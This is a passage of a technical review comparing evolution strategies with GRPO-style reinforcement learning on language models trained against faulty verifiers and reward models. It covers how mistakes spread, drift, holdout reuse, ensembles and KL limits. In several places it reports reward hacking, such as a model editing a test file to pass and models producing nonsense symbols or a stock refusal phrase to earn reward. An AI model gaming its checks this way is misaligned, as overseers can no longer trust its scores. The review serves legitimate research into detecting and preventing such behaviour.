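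Real training departs from this because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show that the departure can go in either direction. Suppose the verifier accepts a fraction V of the model's answers on every prompt. Training compares each mark with this average, so a wrong answer gets a push of 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where the verifier rejects it. If the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer on a fraction u of prompts, and the model gives it equally often on all of them, the average push is

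u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

With V = 0.5, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on 80% of prompts becomes more common, and one that it accepts on 20% becomes rarer. V rises as the model improves, so a mistake can spread early in training and fade later. Prompts on which the model gives the wrong answer more often count for more. The formula leaves out other effects of shared weights, which Li and colleagues found to be about as large as the effect it includes. It therefore indicates a tendency rather than an exact threshold.

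Li and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer with 101,706 weights, small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. It learned 64 multiplication questions, and the verifier accepted exactly one wrong answer to each. The number of false positives therefore stayed the same while they varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. At the start, an average of 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. The table shows how this share changed, in percentage points.

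| Training method | A different mistake for each question | The same mistake for all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO with groups of 8 | −10.3 | +66.3 |

The increase of 2.8 points is well within its error, but the two large increases are not. At still higher learning rates, even mistakes that were confined to one question spread to others. To check that shared weights were responsible, Li and colleagues gave every question its own copy of the network. The number of questions that shared a mistake then made almost no difference.

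They also compared two ways of repairing a verifier that accepted one wrong answer shared by all questions and another specific to each question. Either repair removed the same number of false positives, but removing the shared answer raised true accuracy more, by 8 points at the lower learning rate and 38 at the higher one. The faulty verifier gave the model at least 97% of the possible marks in all of these runs, so its score did not show when true accuracy was lower.

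Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier studies of language models disagree. In one study, the test suites had gaps specific to each programming problem, and training didn't make the resulting false positives more common. In another, the model could cheat on every problem by editing the test file, and training made it cheat more. Nobody has measured how widely the accepted mistakes were shared in either study, so the explanation remains a guess. Li and colleagues also planted the mistakes in their own experiment instead of letting the model discover them, and a mistake in a real language model is rarely one identical string.

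### What carries over to zeroth-order training

The curves in d are the least likely to carry over to ES. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare optimisers, because a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward. ES causes such changes when the model's weights drift. An ES model and a best-of-N model with the same KL divergence may therefore have been optimised by very different amounts.

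Aouad and colleagues' limit on what M comparisons can achieve should apply to any optimiser, to the extent that their model of answers is realistic, because the proof does not depend on how the optimiser uses the comparisons.

Random verifier errors affect ES and reinforcement learning similarly. If a perturbed model's true accuracy is q, its expected score is a + Jq, so the errors shrink real differences between models to J times their original size. In the earlier example with 200 separate prompts per model, flipping 20% of the marks (J = 0.6) would cut the surviving signal from 49% to 32%. Restoring it would take about 2.8 times as many prompts (1/J²).

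Separate errors should do more harm than shared ones, as they did in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. Suppose two perturbed models answer the same prompts and get different marks on 10% of them. If the verifier flips each mark independently with a probability of 10%, they get different marks on 24% of prompts, and the increase is due to noise. If the verifier instead flips both models' marks on a prompt together, the figure stays at 10%.

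Consistent false positives did the most damage in these experiments, especially when they rewarded a common bad habit or applied to most prompts. These errors are in the score itself, so ES has no built-in protection against them. On average, ES follows the slope of a score that combines many prompts, and a trick that works on all of them raises that score more than a trick that works on one.

A plateau might be worse under ES than under GRPO. When every answer passes, GRPO's updates shrink to zero. ES with standardised scores keeps taking full-length steps as long as the perturbed models' scores differ, so a model that has nearly reached a faulty verifier's maximum score could keep drifting and lose true quality. None of these studies tested this, or whether ES is as likely as reinforcement learning to find answers that the verifier wrongly accepts.

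## Do score-only methods exploit flawed scores less than reinforcement learning does?

Score-only methods may avoid exploits that a small change in the weights would destroy, but the evidence is limited. Qiu and colleagues claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning, based on one small experiment in which GRPO sometimes hacked the reward and ES did not. Their main explanation is that ES optimises a region of weights instead of a single point. This could filter out fragile exploits, but it does not protect against a broad bias such as a preference for long answers.

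### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions more briefly. For each question they wrote down the shortest correct answer, and the reward was

−| length of the model's answer − length of the shortest correct answer |

with lengths measured in characters. Nothing in this reward checks whether the answer is right. They reported it on a scale where 1 means that the lengths match and 0 means that they differ by 2,000 characters.

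The training set had only two questions: what 3 + 5 is, and whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The test set had eight other simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and each model gave 20 sampled answers to each.

Both methods generated 30 answers per question at every step and ran for 1,000 steps, with four runs per setting. Qiu and colleagues tried three values of σ for ES, with no KL penalty. For GRPO they tried no KL penalty and ten penalties between 0.01 and 1. The table shows the settings whose average reward was above 0.85, and the standard deviations across runs.

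| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

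The hacked answers were short but contained nonsense symbols instead of words. A larger KL penalty prevented this in GRPO, while ES needed no penalty. The reward also varied much less between runs with ES, with a standard deviation of 8 to 16 when converted back to characters, compared with 76 to 124 for GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues still claimed "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" when they presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The latest version of the paper adds tests on mathematics and puzzles, but no new test of reward hacking.

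### Did ES simply optimise less?

A slow optimiser can look safe because it hasn't yet raised the score far enough to reach the exploits. The table gives some evidence against this explanation for ES. With σ = 0.0015, ES had a higher average reward and a lower KL divergence than any GRPO setting. Compared with GRPO without a penalty, its reward was 0.05 higher at nearly the same KL divergence.

However, the table's averages for the two GRPO settings that sometimes hacked leave out the runs that did. A string of symbols with the right length gets a perfect score, so the hacked runs may have scored higher than any ES run. Leaving them out might also help explain why GRPO's average KL divergence was lowest without a KL penalty, though the spread is so large that that result could be chance.

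ES could also have increased its reward further. Its best average reward, 0.919, still corresponds to an average difference of 162 characters from the shortest correct answer. Longer training or larger steps might have led to hacking. Eight clean runs are also too few to rule out hacking, since a method that hacked in a quarter of its runs would still produce eight clean ones about 10% of the time.

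GRPO's results also depend on its settings. In a comparison of four learning rates, it exceeded a reward of 0.85 only at the highest rate and with a penalty of 0.01 or no penalty. At the two lowest rates, its rewards stayed close to the original model's. A longer run at a lower rate might have produced short, sensible answers, but every run had the same number of steps.

The test was easy in one respect, because a correct short answer earns the full reward. A model that already answers "Red" therefore gains nothing by switching to three symbols. The experiment shows only whether training produces a hack when an honest answer would score just as well. In over-optimisation the hack usually scores higher than any honest answer, and the experiment doesn't test that case.

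Qiu and colleagues measured reward and KL divergence, and used KL divergence as a proxy for how well the model kept its abilities. They say it correlates strongly with question-answering performance. But a low KL divergence on one kind of question doesn't guarantee a low one on others. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on Countdown, its KL divergence on that task was 0.21 under ES and 0.38 under GRPO, which agrees with the conciseness result. They then trained it on mathematics, which shifted its answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 under ES and only 0.01 under GRPO. Over the sequence of four tasks, the average shift on the other tasks was 53% of the shift on the trained task under ES, and 23% under GRPO. The ES figure varied widely across three runs, but Hoy and colleagues conclude that the KL advantage of ES is "not universal".

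### The argument from a region of weights

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation has three steps:

1. ES maximises the average score of the models around the current weights.
2. Reinforcement learning maximises the score of the current weights alone.
3. A hacked model usually has few high-scoring neighbours, so its average is low.

The claim about ES is sound, because ES follows the slope of the smoothed score. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) draws the same distinction. Traditional finite-difference methods estimate the slope at one setting of the weights using tiny perturbations, while ES uses larger ones and doesn't aim for the slope at any single setting. Qiu and colleagues report that, in that work, a network of nearly 167,000 weights was trained with both methods, and the ES models kept more of their performance when their weights were perturbed.

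*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) is compatible with this. It argues that the two estimates become identical as the population grows, but its proof uses perturbations of the same size for both methods. The only remaining difference is that the finite-difference formula subtracts the current model's score from every perturbed model's score, which has no effect in a large population because the random perturbations average to zero. Any protection therefore comes from a large perturbation size σ, whether the method is ES or MeZO.

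GRPO scores one set of weights at a time, but it averages over many sampled answers. This sampling suggests a simpler explanation for the conciseness result, which Qiu and colleagues also mention. Because GRPO samples each token, it has many chances to produce an odd symbol that scores well, and training then makes that symbol more likely. Under greedy decoding, ES produces the symbol only if a perturbation makes it the most probable token. This could explain why only GRPO exploited the score, even if the models that did so were no more fragile than those that didn't.

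The difference in exploration could also make ES more likely to exploit a flawed score. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES can improve weak models because perturbing the weights creates behaviour that the original model would hardly ever sample. Some of that behaviour could exploit the score in ways that GRPO would never find.

### Are hacks fragile?

The argument from regions depends mostly on whether hacked models lose their high scores when their weights change slightly. Take three models with made-up scores:

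| Model | Score | Average score after perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80 | 75 |
| Fragile hack | 100 | 60 |
| Robust hack | 100 | 95 |

The smoothed score ranks the honest model above the fragile hack, but it ranks the robust hack above both.

How much of an exploit survives smoothing depends on its width and on how many directions in the weights have to be right. Suppose the extra score from an exploit falls off as a bell curve of width w in each of k independent directions. Averaging over perturbations of scale σ leaves a fraction

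(1 + σ²/w²)^(−k/2)

of its height. If w equals σ, 71% survives with one direction and 3% with ten. If w is ten times σ, 95% survives even with ten directions. Smoothing also removes narrow improvements that are genuine, because it depends only on the shape of the score.

A steady bias, like the preference for y in the earlier two-weight example, keeps its full strength. A preference for length would also survive wherever small changes in the weights change answer length smoothly.

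Qiu and colleagues don't show that the hacked GRPO models were fragile. They could test this directly by perturbing one of the models with σ = 0.001 and checking whether it still answers in symbols. They describe the smoothing of jagged rewards as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence, but elsewhere they say that ES avoids hacking mainly because it optimises a region.

Some indirect evidence suggests that what GRPO learns is not especially fragile. Hoy and colleagues tested models on the straight line between the final ES and GRPO weights, and accuracy stayed close to or above the level expected from the two endpoints. The halfway model is about 87 units from the GRPO model, nearly the length of a perturbation at their σ of 0.0015 (about 95). But the halfway model also keeps half of the changes that ES made, and they studied accurate models rather than hacked ones.

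Late in Dailey and colleagues' runs, every perturbed model scored below the current one, so ES doesn't always end in a region of equally good models either.

Many of the hacks in the verifier experiments, such as opening with "Certainly", writing "python" or giving only roughly correct sums, would also probably persist after a small change in the model's weights. If so, smoothing would barely reduce the reward for them, and ES could learn them too.

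### Training against a learned reward model

Reward models are a harder test than a length rule because they can contain many errors that nobody has identified. In *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models*, Galatolo, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a two-point method called ZOPrO to train language models on summarisation, translation and conversation against a reward model.

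ZOPrO chooses its perturbations using two patterns observed in ordinary preference training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, in rounds that each ended with an update to the reward model. The language model's change in one round tended to resemble its change in the previous round. It was also nearly perpendicular to the change in the reward model, which has the same structure as the language model apart from an added output. Early in a round, ZOPrO's perturbations mostly follow the language model's change from the previous round. Later they become mostly random, except that ZOPrO removes any component along the reward model's last change.

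Galatolo and colleagues report that ZOPrO consistently raised the reward and converged about as quickly as methods that use backpropagation, though it fell short of some of the best ones. A higher reward alone doesn't establish that the answers improved.

The design also makes ZOPrO a poor test of whether zeroth-order methods exploit flawed scores less. After each round, a judge compares pairs of the model's new answers, and the program retrains the reward model on the results. This can correct errors that training has started to exploit, so the updated reward model, rather than the optimiser, might explain a lack of hacking. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) is more recent work on the same problem.

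Qiu and colleagues don't base their claim on any run against a judge model, human ratings or an audit of the whole model. Neither the conciseness experiment nor ZOPrO's reward gains show how true quality changes as a zeroth-order method raises such a score.

### Rankings that change with model size

Even with a good measure of quality, a comparison at one model size could mislead. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three reinforcement-learning methods, none of them zeroth-order, on models that take both images and text. The methods were GRPO; RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group; and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that sets separate limits on how far an answer's probability can rise and fall in one update.

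The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. The reward was deliberately flawed. It gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 for any other answer. As a stand-in for true quality, a 235-billion-parameter model judged how many of the trained models' answers were hacks.

GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53% across model sizes, and RLOO's was 67 to 68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% with 2 billion parameters to 48.5% with 4 billion and 45.5% with 8 billion. DAPO therefore roughly matched RLOO on the smallest model but had the lowest rate of the three on the largest, so a comparison at one size may not hold at others. Qiu and colleagues compared ES with GRPO on conciseness at only one size.

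Some of GRPO's advantage may come from slower learning. On the smallest model, RLOO was the fastest to reach a high reward and GRPO was the slowest. Yao and colleagues think GRPO's normalisation dampens the extreme reward, which slows both learning and exploitation. If so, GRPO's lead might shrink if the methods were compared at equal reward.

The choice of reward also made a large difference. In a separate experiment with GRPO-style training of the 2-billion-parameter model, a reward that strongly encouraged refusal led to a hacking rate of 42.6%.

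A reward that also checked for keywords from a reference answer cut this to 25.5%. Larger models hacked less under the first reward, but 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were still worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning.

ES would probably learn the refusal phrase too, if some perturbed models produced it. A model that gives the same refusal to every question is likely to keep doing so after a small change in its weights, so smoothing would not remove the exploit. But if no perturbed model produced the exact phrase under greedy decoding, ES could not learn it, whereas GRPO could still find it by sampling.

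## What protects true quality when the scores are noisy?

The remedy depends on the kind of error. More measurements reduce independent error, and new prompts reduce the error from a fixed prompt set, but neither helps when the judge favours long answers. That case requires a better evaluator or a limit on how far training can go. Drift requires separate remedies because it can lower quality even when the scores are exact.

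### Enough prompts to tell a gain from luck

During training, larger batches and populations average out independent error, and noisy scores often slow learning without reversing it. The error causes more harm when someone interprets the results, because they can't tell a small gain from a lucky score.

Suppose a model's true accuracy rises from 50% to 52%. If the old and new models each answer their own n prompts, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(0.5/n). A common test accepts a difference as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. With 4,800 prompts per model, 2 points is 1.96 standard errors, so the test detects the improvement only half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 9,800 prompts per model.

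If both models answer the same n prompts and get different marks on a fraction q of them, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about √(q/n), and far fewer prompts are enough.

| Comparison | Prompts to detect 2 points half the time | Prompts to detect it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts for each model | 4,800 | 9,800 |
| Same prompts, marks differ on 20% | 1,900 | 3,900 |
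| Same prompts, marks differ on 10% | 960 | 2,000 |
| Same prompts, marks differ on 5% | 480 | 970 |

These are minimum figures. If the usual standard errors are 40% too small, as Messing (2026) found for some pipelines, every number in the table nearly triples.

Even paired tests on thousands of items often can't distinguish between good competitors. In the photo-quality contest, Blum and Hardt compared the top entry on the public leaderboard with the next nine, using paired tests on the 8,400 private items. After they corrected for the number of tests, only two of the nine differed significantly from the leader.

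Sharing prompts also improves the choice of checkpoint. In the earlier example, ten checkpoints each answered a different set of 200 prompts, and the winner appeared to be 5.7 points above average but was really 0.4 above. If they all answer the same 200 prompts and any two differ on 10% of them, the winner appears to be 2.9 points above average and is really 0.8 above.

The remaining exaggeration disappears if the trainer scores the winner again on fresh prompts before reporting its gain. The original model should answer the same prompts, and the table shows how many are needed. Another 200 would leave a standard error of about 2.2 points. Re-scoring corrects the reported gain but does not improve the choice of checkpoint. It also stops working if the trainer dislikes the result and tries other checkpoints on the same prompts until one does well.

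### New prompts and protected test sets

If each of 500 training steps uses 200 new prompts, the average pull towards the prompts' quirks is about as strong as with a single set of 100,000 prompts, or about 22 times weaker than with the same 200 throughout. This requires a large supply of prompts that can be scored reliably. Random batches from a small pool help less, because the pool's own quirks remain. Abdi and colleagues' ES runs and Dailey and colleagues' main runs used fixed sets of problems, so neither tests this remedy.

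When prompts are scarce, the trainer can keep some out of training and use them to check progress. The number of prompts needed grows slowly with the number of checks, as long as the results don't influence the run. Under a standard bound, a model's score on 4,600 prompts is within 2 points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence. For 100 checkpoints saved at fixed intervals, 10,400 prompts give the same guarantee for all of them at once.

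The guarantee fails once the scores affect what the trainer tries next. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the votes of the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data.

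Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what each check reveals. It stores the best score so far and releases a new one only if it beats the old one by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 5 points, it can release at most about 20 improvements, however many models it checks. This leaves relatively few sequences of answers that someone could use to fit the test set.

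One version of the Ladder automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference. For 1,000 prompts and models that differ on 10% of them, this margin is 1 point. In simulations of the leaderboard attack, this version's error was no larger than the error expected from the luckiest random submission. On the real contest's 1,785 submissions, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. The formal guarantee is much weaker, limiting the error only to about 22 points for 500 submissions and 4,000 labels.

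Running many Ladders on the same test set weakens the protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A trainer who compares 20 settings of σ and α, each with its own record score, is like a participant with 20 accounts. Keeping a single record score across all the runs avoids this.

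Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout method, compares a model's accuracy on the training and held-out sets each time someone asks for its accuracy. If the two agree to within a threshold, such as 4 points plus some random noise, it returns the training accuracy. Otherwise it returns the held-out accuracy with noise added. After doing the latter a fixed number of times, it stops returning results.

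In the coin-flip simulation, this prevented the overfitting. In another simulation, where 20 of the attributes did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. But a threshold of 4 points is too coarse to confirm a 2-point gain. The proof also requires an unrealistically large test set, with about 10 million held-out examples to guarantee errors below 4 points over 500 queries, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings aren't meant for direct use.

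They also describe a simpler scheme, SparseValidate, that suits a training run. Each check on the held-out set returns only yes or no, for instance on whether accuracy has fallen by more than 3 points, and the run stops at the first yes. Suppose the probability of a false alarm is one in a million for any model chosen without looking at the set. The earlier answers can raise that probability to at most about one in 10,000 at the hundredth check.

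These schemes all protect the choice of checkpoint, but none can supply the scores for ES updates. Late in a run, when every perturbed model is worse than the current one, the Ladder would return the same score for all of them.

### Several reward models instead of one

If reward models have different errors, combining their scores can cancel some of them. Suppose five reward models in the earlier two-weight example give exact scores except for their preferences for y, which are 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. Their average still has a preference of 1, so training ends with the same true quality as before, −0.5. Subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores from their mean penalises answers on which the scores differ. This lowers the preference to 0.65 and improves the final quality to −0.21. If all five models had a preference of 1, their scores would never differ and the penalty would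 have no effect.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested such ensembles with best-of-N and PPO. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on every task. For each task and size, the 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. But on both dialogue and summaries, two models with different pretraining gave their top scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same answers.

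Ensembles of five reward models outperformed single ones, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The best ensembles therefore take a lot of compute, since each member needs its own pretraining. Reward models are trained on comparisons that show only which answer to a prompt is better, so each model can add its own arbitrary constant to all its scores for that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that keeps these constants near zero, because otherwise a median or minimum across models would be meaningless.

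In experiments with artificial labels, Coste and colleagues (2023) argued that ensembles effectively mitigate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and found that some hacks remained because every model in the ensemble made the same mistake. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

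*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit in a model trained on several evaluators' judgements instead of correct answers. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while true accuracy on GSM8K fell.

### Penalties for uncertain rewards

A single reward model can also show when its scores are unreliable. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), use the list of numbers, e, that a reward model computes for each answer just before its final score. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers. The uncertainty is

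b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where M adds up the products eeᵀ over all the answers in the reward model's training data, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and b sets the overall scale. Answers unlike the training data get a high uncertainty. For example, suppose every e has length 1, the constant is 1 and the types of answer point in perpendicular directions. A type that appeared 10,000 times then has an uncertainty of 0.01b, and one that appeared four times has 0.45b.

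Their training method, AdvPO, maximises the average reward under the worst set of final weights that is plausible given this uncertainty. This is less cautious than penalising each answer separately, which in effect assumes a different worst set of weights for each answer. AdvPO also subtracts the reward of reference answers, such as good answers written by people, so that errors shared by the model's answers and the reference answers tend to cancel.

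Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO on 7-billion-parameter models, using GPT-4 and human labellers to compare its answers with those of other methods. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost. The rest were ties.

| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue, better / worse | Summaries, better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with the same reference answers | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
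| PPO with three 7B reward models and a penalty for disagreement | 29.3 / 21.9 | 60 / 33 |

AdvPO's lead on summaries shrinks when PPO also uses the reference answers, so much of its large gain there seems to come from those answers. But AdvPO also beat the ensemble, and it needs only one reward model and a matrix that it computes in advance.

The uncertainty that AdvPO uses depends on which answers are in the training data, not on how people labelled them. If labellers consistently preferred long answers, and the data contain many of them, a long answer gets a high reward with low uncertainty. AdvPO therefore guards against unfamiliar answers, but not against a bias the reward model has learned from many examples.

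### How much KL divergence to allow

A limit on KL divergence keeps the model near answers that the reward model can score reliably, but Eisenstein and colleagues point out that it doesn't correct the reward model's errors and can prevent real improvements. In their experiments, ensembles and KL penalties worked best together.

The best limit on KL divergence depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget only with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. By their earlier argument, the comparisons can guide a choice among only about 2pM answers to any one prompt, where p is the fraction of answers relevant to it. Choosing the best of these takes a KL divergence of about log(2pM), and any further divergence changes the model in ways the comparisons can't support.

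The theory is more useful for adjusting a budget as data grows than for choosing the initial one. With M = 100,000 and p = 0.1, the upper bound on the gain stops growing at a budget of 9.9, but the procedure in the proof is guaranteed to make use of a budget of only 3.8. Choosing a budget this way also requires p, which is unknown in practice. A trainer who has found a good budget by experiment could raise it by 1.2 to 2.3 after collecting ten times as many comparisons.

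A KL penalty can also limit accuracy when the scores are sound. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the ideal model under a penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β). Starting from 20% accuracy, it reaches 40% with β = 1 and 93% with β = 0.25.

As Li and colleagues note, the ideal model keeps the starting model's mix of accepted answers at every β, even with a faulty verifier. In the earlier example, the starting model gives 20% right answers and 5% accepted wrong ones. The ideal model gives 38% right and 9.5% accepted wrong with β = 1, and 76% right and 19% accepted wrong with β = 0.25. A stronger penalty therefore reduces false positives and right answers in the same proportion.

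### Limiting drift

Larger populations and smaller steps both reduce drift but require more evaluations. Liang and colleagues suggest early stopping, shrinking the steps once progress levels off, and increasing the population or reducing σ during the run. They compared several population sizes, and the results support using larger populations, but they didn't test the other suggestions. With standardised scores, reducing σ alone wouldn't reduce the drift.

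Lowering the learning rate linearly from α to zero reduces the squared drift to a third of what a constant α gives over the same number of steps, but it also halves the progress if the slope stays constant. In a real run the slope is usually steepest at the start, when the steps are longest, so less than half the progress should be lost.

Early stopping requires no extra training. In the earlier example with 128 directions and N = 4, stopping after 20 steps keeps the score at 0.74, which would otherwise fall to 0.19. Hoy and colleagues' ES models also kept more of what they had learned earlier when trained for 100 steps per task instead of 300. The peak is hard to recognise, since a fall of 1 point can easily be noise. Early stopping also works against over-optimisation if the held-out evaluator doesn't share the training score's bias. It protects an unscored ability only if the trainer tests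 that ability during the run.

Another option is to pull the weights back towards the starting model after each step, by a fraction γ of their distance from it. The variance of the drift, which would otherwise keep growing, then levels off at about the amount that builds up in 1/(2γ) steps without the pull, or 50 steps for γ = 0.01. But progress along a constant slope also levels off, at about the amount made in 1/γ steps without the pull. The table applies this to the same example with N = 4.

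| Pull per step (γ) | Eventual score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.005 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 |

A weak pull toward the starting weights removes most of the loss from drift, while a strong one also undoes useful learning. The example favours this method because most directions start at their best position. The pull requires a second copy of the weights, unless the program trains only a small set of added weights that start with no effect.

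### Why KL can't replace distance between weights

KL divergence and distance in weight space can give opposite rankings of how much fine-tuning methods change a model. In Hoy and colleagues' Countdown experiments, ES moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO did but had the lower KL divergence on the task. A distance limit that suited GRPO would therefore stop ES almost immediately, while a KL limit that suited GRPO would let ES move the weights much further.

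For small changes, KL divergence is approximately ½ · (sum of Fᵢxᵢ²), where xᵢ is the movement along direction i and Fᵢ measures how strongly the answers respond to it. Suppose F is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Moving 0.1 along the first or 10 along the second gives the same KL divergence of 0.5, although the second movement is 100 times as long.

The sensitivities also depend on the prompts, so a KL limit measured on puzzles can miss damage on other kinds of prompts. Measuring KL on varied prompts reduces this problem. Distance between weights doesn't depend on prompts and is a better measure of drift, but it can miss a short move in a sensitive direction that makes the model exploit the score.

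Adding a KL penalty to the score doesn't directly limit drift in ES either. Standardising the scores keeps the updates the same length, so the penalty only changes which perturbed models count as better. The penalty can pull the weights back only along directions where the change in KL is large enough to stand out from the noise.

### Evidence from zeroth-order training

The remedies for drift have the most direct support in zeroth-order training, and those for systematic error have the least.

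| Remedy | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| Larger populations, fewer steps | ES on language models |
| Repeated scoring | Classical ES on simple test functions |
| Ladder, reusable holdout | Simulated data; for the Ladder, also one real contest |
| Reward-model ensembles | Best-of-N and PPO |
| AdvPO | PPO |
| KL penalty | Reinforcement learning |
| KL budget that grows with log M | Best-of-N and reweighted answers |
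| Pulling weights back | Only the calculation above, for ES |

Galatolo and colleagues retrained the reward model during zeroth-order training, but they didn't isolate the effect of this on true quality.

Ensembles and uncertainty penalties change the score, so a trainer could use them in ES without changing the update rule. AdvPO's penalty seems to suit ES particularly well because it applies to the average of many answers, and ES already scores each perturbed model on a batch. But the tests with PPO and best-of-N cover only the answers those methods reached. ES might find different ones, including answers that all the reward models overrate.
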